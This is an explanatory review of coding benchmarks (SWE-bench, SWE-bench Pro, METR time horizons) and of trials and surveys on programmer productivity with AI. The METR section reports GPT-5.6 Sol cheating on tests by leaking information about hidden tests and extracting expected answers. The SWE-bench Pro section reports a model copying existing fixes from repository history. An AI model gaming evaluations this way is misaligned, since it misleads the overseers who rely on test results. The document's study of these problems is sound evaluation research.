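In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned old GitHub issues, which are messages that report a bug or ask for a feature, into test questions almost automatically. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project's maintainers (the people who decide what goes in) had merged, that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's tests, since a contributor who fixes a bug often adds a test for it. They then ran these tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept the 2,294 pull requests for which at least one test went from failing to passing.

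If the library's website were one of these projects, a user might open an issue because fines go above five euros. The pull request would contain the line with `min` and a test that expects 500 cents after 40 days. The old code returns 800 and fails this test. The model receives the issue and the old code, but neither the test nor the human fix. It writes its own change, which a script applies before running the tests. The model gets credit only if the new test passes and the older ones, typically about fifty, still pass too.

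The average codebase had 438,000 lines, and the average human fix changed 33. No model could read that much code at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick files for it. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. It solved 4.8% when the team gave it the files that the human fix had changed, and 5.9% when they also hid all the code more than 15 lines away from the fix. Finding the right code was therefore part of the difficulty, but Claude 2 still failed nearly every task when shown where to look. It also had to write each change in a single attempt, without running any code.

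Some of the tasks were unfair, and in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers to a task. The 500 that survived became SWE-bench Verified. The best score on these was 74.9% in August 2025 and 80.9% by February 2026. (Claude 2's 1.96% came from the full, unfiltered set, so the two ends of this climb aren't strictly comparable.)

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen six points in six months, which was slow by then, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were at fault. Its report, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covers 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers examined each problem. They judged 59.4% of the 138 to be so faulty that even the best programmer would struggle to pass.

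In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a problem from the code checker Pylint import a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't mention. One such problem came from a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three bugs. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% of the problems had various other faults.

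The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard problems, so it amounts to 82 of the full 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%, so the best model was already close to the highest score a model could legitimately reach. This assumes that the other 362 problems are sound, which is plausible because o3 solved them regularly, though that wouldn't expose tests that are too lenient.

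OpenAI was more worried that models sometimes passed tasks they should have had almost no chance of solving. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as nearly impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't requested in the issue. The model added it after recalling in its written reasoning that Django had perhaps introduced such a parameter around version 4.1, which was correct.

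A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen its questions or answers during training. Benchmarks made from public code are especially prone to this because AI companies train on the same repositories. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for 15 turns on each task. All three models reproduced human-written fixes or exact details of the issues for some tasks. Gemini gave details of a fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

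Jimenez and colleagues had checked for something similar in 2023 by comparing scores on issues from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. That result is evidently no longer reassuring. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination adds, and a model that can recite a fix when asked may not have relied on it during the test. But nobody can tell from a score alone whether a model worked out a fix or remembered it, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified.

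### SWE-bench Pro, and looking up the answer

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and had shown milder signs of contamination, but the advice lasted less than five months. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and by July OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Pro too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of SWE-bench Pro. In one, an automatic filter checked the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Codex-based agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, human engineers, five to a task, counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on roughly 30% and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-bench Pro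 is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This lower figure doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are so thin that an incomplete fix passes.

The best score of 80.3% looks odd if 30% of the tasks are broken, because even a model that solved every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach it. Part of the explanation is that some tests check too little. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

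Models can also look up the answer. An agent may find the human fix on the web or in the repository, which may include a record of later changes. Cursor, which makes a code editor and a competing model, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, according to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix without looking it up, though it may have remembered some of the fixes. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

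OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks for testing models. Contributors to open-source projects write their tests to check one change, often after a long discussion that the model isn't given, so these tests are poorly suited to evaluating models. New, private tasks would avoid much of this problem. But they would also be harder for outsiders to audit, and finding the faults in the public tasks required outside engineers and months of work.

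### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Even a fair test leaves out a lot of what a reviewer looks for. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI models can do, therefore asked maintainers to review code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed its tests. The changes covered 95 issues and came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

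The maintainers didn't know who had written each change. METR mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so their decisions were evidently noisy. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this correction, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark's on average, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests weren't fit to merge. Some rejected changes broke other code or didn't properly fix the bug, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The later Anthropic models improved mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker than them in this respect.

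METR also included 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected good code for only one issue. That seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 59.4%, but the samples were very different. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and its published examples come from projects that METR's maintainers didn't cover.

The agents were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and could not respond to comments, as human contributors normally can. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality problems. There was some evidence that maintainers' scores were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR compared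 only models that had been the best at their release. All five models are now at least a year old.

In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later sample. The maintainers' verdicts are therefore the better evidence about small fixes, but they provide little evidence about large ones. For fixes of either size, a benchmark score of 80% does not show that a project could hand over 80% of its issues and merge the results.

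### How the time horizon works

Like most benchmarks, SWE-bench also leaves little room to measure improvement once models score 80 or 90%, and scores on the next benchmark aren't comparable with the old ones. METR's time horizon avoids this by putting tasks of all sizes on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them.

METR first times people doing the tasks, then has each model attempt them and records how often it succeeds. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, the original collection combined three sets of tasks. These ranged from 66 small steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

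METR then plots success against the logarithm of human time, on which the step from 5 to 10 minutes is as wide as the step from 5 to 10 hours. Models do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls smoothly from 100% to 0%. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

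where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals H, the fraction t/H is 1 and p is one half.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Putting both into the formula gives a k of about 0.58, and the resulting curve implies a 63% chance of success on a two-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour one and 33% on a sixteen-hour one. The decline is so gradual that a small change in success rates on long tasks can move the 50% point by hours.

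The horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long a model can work by itself, and the model may need far less or more time. A model with a five-hour horizon fails at half of five-hour jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that people can safely delegate such jobs to it. The horizon at 80% success is more useful where failures are serious or hard to spot.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for some well-known models:

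| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts it at roughly 3.5 months for recent models, which means about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. Its author expected growth to return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of the companies' computing budgets that they couldn't keep scaling it up as fast. Commenters on the post noticed that Opus 4.6 rose above the earlier trend in the 50% horizons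 but not in the 80% horizons. Some METR staff suspected noise in the 50% figures, which could explain the difference.

A constant doubling rate for time horizons also doesn't imply that models improve at a constant rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and o1 lie near the two ends of this flat range, so some of the growth between them may have required little improvement in ability. The growth from 40 minutes to 12 hours lies outside the range and can't be explained this way.

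In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can mark all of the tasks, none involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes or limit the resources a model may use. He also says the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. These are good reasons not to apply the "12 hours" figure to ordinary office work, but they are weaker objections to comparing models, because every model is measured on the same tasks and against the same human times. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter.

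### The shortage of long tasks

To place the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually doesn't. It is running out of tasks that models usually fail. METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. For version 1.1, it increased the total number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Each new long task is expensive to add because somebody has to work on it for a day or more to get a time.

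The increase wasn't enough to measure Opus 4.6 precisely. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the data were reasonably compatible with anything from 5 to 66 hours (the 95% confidence interval). David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, had an estimated horizon half as long, and Lee points out that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration between the two models was real.

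### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended mainly on a decision about scoring. METR (2026) reports that it detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, a form of reward hacking. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

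| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each rule has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, when it may only have preferred the shortcut. If the attempt counts as a success, the horizon partly measures skill at breaking into tests. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but METR doesn't consider any of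 the three figures robust. Adding more long tasks wouldn't solve this problem alone, because a model can cheat on those too.

METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. This evidence is weaker than METR's own measurement would be, and a sudden jump in ability could not be predicted from the trend. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

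### Longer and more open tasks

METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

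That gap probably exists because programming benchmarks, like reinforcement learning, need results that a computer can check. The benchmarks therefore cover the work that models have been trained on most, and a trend in coding scores may not carry over to work like choosing a research direction.

Two of METR's new tasks test judgment more directly. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the move to more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Tests like these are slower to run and harder to repeat than SWE-bench, because a person has to decide what counts as good.

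## Experiments and surveys on how fast programmers work with AI

Benchmarks test models working alone, but programmers usually give a model instructions and check its results, so researchers also have to measure how fast people work with AI. Comparing programmers who use AI with those who don't can mislead, because the most enthusiastic or skilled may have adopted it first. A randomised trial avoids this by choosing at random which programmers can use AI, or which tasks they can use it for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups then differ little except in their use of AI.

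### Trials of Copilot at home and at work

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, just before its general release. They hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, and randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot. The other 50 could search the internet but not use Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed twelve tests. The programmers could see the tests, and they earned more for finishing sooner.

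Thirty-five people in each group finished. Among them, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group took 161. That is 55.8% less time, or about 2.3 times the speed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, so the trial gives good evidence of a gain but only a rough idea of its size. The averages leave out about a quarter of the participants, who didn't finish. Apart from the tests, nobody checked the quality of the code. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

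*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) covers developers' ordinary working weeks, which are quite different from one set task with a bonus for speed. It uses data from trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran on their own staff. The companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to Copilot, which was then mainly a completion tool. The paper counts the pull requests that each developer completed per week.

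| Company | Trial | Developers | Change in weekly pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% |

(The intervals follow from the published standard errors. The combined analysis covers somewhat fewer developers than the three trials add up to.)

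These percentages are estimates for developers who used Copilot because they got early access. Many who got access didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%. To correct for this, the team in effect divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in take-up. For example, if access raises a group's output by 4%, and 40% of the group start using the tool because of it, those users' output must have risen by about 10%. Dividing by a small difference in take-up also magnifies chance variation, which was already large, since Microsoft's developers completed no pull requests in 63% of their weeks.

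The combined 26% is an average that gives more weight to the more precise trials, and Microsoft's trial carries nearly two thirds of the weight. The same data give only 6% when the comparison also uses differences in when developers chose to adopt Copilot. Cui and colleagues trust this figure less, because people who choose to adopt a tool may differ from those who don't, but it lies just inside the interval around 26%. They also report a trial that Accenture abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Under cautious assumptions about who used Copilot, pull requests there fell by 39%, though that estimate is too noisy to mean much alone. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

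The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded (a build turns source code into a runnable program) fell by 17%.

Microsoft's data also suggest that AI helps less experienced developers more. MIT Sloan reports gains of 27 to 39% for recent hires and junior developers and 8 to 13% for senior ones. "For those who are more experienced we actually don't see much of an effect," Demirer said.

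### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

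METR randomised tasks rather than developers. Each developer listed real issues to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor that already included a coding agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own times, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

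Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own estimates, and the 19% figure adjusts for this. Other ways of measuring time and analysing the data gave similar results. Screen recordings showed little cheating.

The recordings also show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Waiting took only 4% of the time, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9%. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

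Sixteen people is a small sample, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero, but a substantial speed-up in this setting would likely have shown up in the results.

### From twice the speed to a slowdown

The earliest of these trials used the weakest tool and found the largest gain, so the differences in results must come largely from the people, the work and the way researchers measured it.

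Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five: the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of the projects, unreliable AI output, unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked, and too much optimism about when AI would help. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew more about.

A programmer who has maintained the library's website for five years remembers that the script for reminder letters has its own copy of the fine formula. She can fix both copies in a few minutes, perhaps less time than she would need to explain the problem to an AI and check its answer. A newcomer might spend an hour finding the second copy, so AI could save him much more time. Peng and colleagues' freelancers were closer to the newcomer's position. They had no old code to understand and no reviewer to satisfy, and the kind of web server they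 wrote is common in the code that models learn from.

AI doesn't always make programmers much faster, even on set tasks. Becker and colleagues cite a trial by Paradis and colleagues that found a 21% speed-up. *Dear Diary* (2024) mentions an average gain of 42% at ANZ Bank. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues that found no significant difference in completion time.

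The measured effect of AI also depends on how a study measures output. In METR's trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Counting lines would have shown a large gain from AI, even though the tasks took 19% longer. Pull requests are a better unit than lines, but developers can split the same work into more of them. Cui and colleagues reply that an organisation's habits keep the size of pull requests fairly stable. That is plausible for code completion in 2022 and 2023, but riskier to assume for agents that open pull requests themselves. METR avoided the problem by having developers define each task before it was randomly decided whether they could use AI.

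Researchers across the wider literature agree even less on what to measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts. A typical study used five. They conclude that assistants can support productivity but that the evidence doesn't justify a simple answer for all settings.

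Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is uncertain. Becker and colleagues call their analysis of causes speculative, because dividing 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves too few in each for firm conclusions. They also stress that even the tools of early 2025 might substantially speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### METR's follow-up and the vanishing control group

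In August 2025 METR began a new trial with the latest tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in a wider range of projects. With AI, tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include increases in time, so a slowdown is possible for either group.

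METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held some tasks back for the same reason. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand.

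A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the last task, the trial measures no saving.

METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made doing a dull task without AI less attractive and may have kept some people away. Selection continued after tasks were randomly assigned, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

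METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for these developers, and that AI sped them up more in early 2026 than a year before. The argument that the estimates are too low is convincing, because the missing tasks are mostly ones on which people expected AI to help a lot. But it doesn't establish how much too low they are, and those expectations could be wrong, as they were in METR's first trial. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

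Microsoft had a milder form of the same problem in an earlier trial of Copilot, which it ended early because developers in the control group were asking for access. A trial needs people willing to work without the tool, and they become rarer and less typical as the tool improves.

The agents of late 2026 also make it unclear what counts as time spent on a task. Some developers in METR's follow-up worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Suppose a programmer spends 20 minutes describing a task, an agent works on it for five hours, and the programmer then spends 40 minutes reviewing the result. The task took one hour if only the programmer's attention counts, or six if the wait counts too. If the programmer directs four such agents at once, neither number is a good measure of a day's output.

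METR also asked the developers in its first trial to submit tasks of at most two hours, or to break up longer ones. That kept the measurements manageable, but people now give agents much larger jobs. They also use agents for work they would never have started by hand, which has no natural baseline without AI for comparison. Follow-up data from late 2025 can't directly show the effect of GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

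METR is considering several remedies. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade developers to work without AI. Set tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but they would be artificial, like the task in the web server experiment. METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then not hold back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and METR would need many more developers to detect the same effect.

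### Felt speed and measured speed

Asking programmers how much AI helps is easier than running trials, which have become very hard to run. Self-reports are already the most common evidence on programmers' productivity, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study at Microsoft. METR's first trial gives good reason to be careful with self-reports.

Before starting, the 16 developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

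The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect), so they knew which tasks would take longer but misjudged how AI would affect those times. Becker and colleagues suggest that some may have accepted slower work because it was easier, since several said that working with AI took less effort. Someone who finishes a task less tired could easily believe it took less time.

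Programmers don't always overestimate the benefit. Participants in Peng and colleagues' experiment guessed that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. Researchers therefore can't correct survey estimates by subtracting a standard amount.

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of how programming feels with and without AI, suggests one reason programmers might find it hard to judge time. Respondents reported less deep focus, less control over the design of their code and more switching between tasks when they used AI. They also lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. They reported almost no difference in how much they fixed bugs or solved hard problems on their own. The survey didn't test whether broken concentration distorts people's sense of time.

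From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth to them, their team or its leaders because of AI (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

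Speed and value can diverge because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. Suppose a library's programmer used to spend her whole 40-hour week on essential work. With AI, she spends 30 hours on essential work that would have taken 45 by hand, and 10 hours on charts of overdue books that would have taken 75. The week's output would have taken 120 hours by hand, so she can truthfully report that she is 3 times as fast. But if the charts are worth only 10 hours of essential work done by hand, the value of her week has risen from 40 of those hours to 55, or about 1.4 times.

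For AI research, value is the more useful measure, because producing three times as many charts doesn't bring the next model three times closer. It is also harder to estimate. Two of METR's questions about value should have produced roughly equivalent answers, but the results differed noticeably. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. In March 2025, METR's first trial was in progress, and developers in that trial felt faster while working more slowly. The survey covered different people doing different work, so the two results don't contradict each other, but its respondents may also have overestimated how much AI helped them.

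METR had other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported lower gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and judged that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented.

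People's answers to the survey's different questions were moderately consistent, which counts in its favour but doesn't show that their beliefs are accurate. The same doubt applies to AI companies' polls of their own staff. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, though METR calls this weak evidence. The answers varied widely, METR had only rough estimates of people's salaries, and what employees would pay is a poor measure of a benefit that goes mainly to their employers. The survey is much better evidence that technical workers believe AI has become more useful than it is evidence that AI has doubled the value of their work.

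### Whether programmers still learn

Someone who finishes a task without understanding the code may lose time later, when it fails. Trials that measure only how long the task takes don't count this lost time. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn while completing a task.

The experiment included 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Nearly all had at least four years of experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with the library, and half could ask a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

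The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about three quarters of a standard deviation. Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. In its summary, Anthropic gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other. The largest gap was in debugging, which matters because people who supervise AI need to notice when its code is wrong. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned more by fixing them.

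Participants used the assistant in very different ways, which Shen and Tamkin sorted by watching the screen recordings:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
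| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The table is a weak basis for advice because the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious, and might have scored well with any method. Only access to the assistant was randomly assigned, so the experiment supports only the overall difference between having it and not having it. It also covers a single session, with a quiz immediately afterwards.

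Keeping the control group from using AI was hard in this study too. In the first pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway. A stricter warning only lowered this to about 25%, so the researchers had to switch to a recruitment platform where they could record screens.

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than chat does, because agents require less thought from the user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested a similar hypothesis in *(Im)Paired Programming*, published in July 2026. In their trial, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

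The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent users did slightly better at this, apparently because they started from better code, but they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that advantage. Students who pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. The agent users still preferred their tool because it was quick and easy.

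That trial compares an agent with a deliberately limited chatbot, so it doesn't measure how either compares with no AI. GPT-4.1 is also far weaker than current models. A better agent might explain its code more clearly, or it might work so reliably that users stop reading the code. The outcome probably depends as much on the tool's design as on the model's strength.

An experiment with novices shows that poor understanding of code can cause trouble later. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), participants first built a working course-enrollment application. The researchers then removed an instruction that made the program wait for data, along with the code that undid failed changes. The application still appeared to work under ideal conditions. Novices who had used AI without restrictions looked for the fault in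 the buttons and other visible parts, and largely ignored the code that fetched the data.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments on learning often find that AI improves performance on the task while unaided ability stays flat or falls. The paper doesn't claim that the same thing is happening to the profession over years, which is a separate question. Records of AI use at work cover many more people, but they don't show what those people could do without AI.

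*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closer to measuring long-term effects by following 10,419 users of the contest website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those on the rosters of two elite contests that forbid AI. The most capable students may have used AI to practise more effectively, while others used it instead of practising. But AI use was not randomly assigned, so the students who reached the elite contests might have improved just as fast without it.

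## Records of AI-assisted programming at companies and in open-source projects

Software companies and GitHub keep dated records of nearly every code change. Researchers can use these records to follow thousands of programmers through years of ordinary work, including the period since agents arrived, without asking anyone to give up AI. But the programmers chose when to start using AI, so researchers need another way to estimate what would have happened without it.

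### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

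The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise may have come from things that affected everyone, such as pressure from the target. The researchers used difference-in-differences to separate these from the effect of AI. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 32 after starting to use AI, while a colleague who hasn't started goes from 20 to 25. Their output has grown by factors of 1.6 and 1.25, so AI is estimated to have multiplied the first developer's output by 1.6/1.25, or 1.28.

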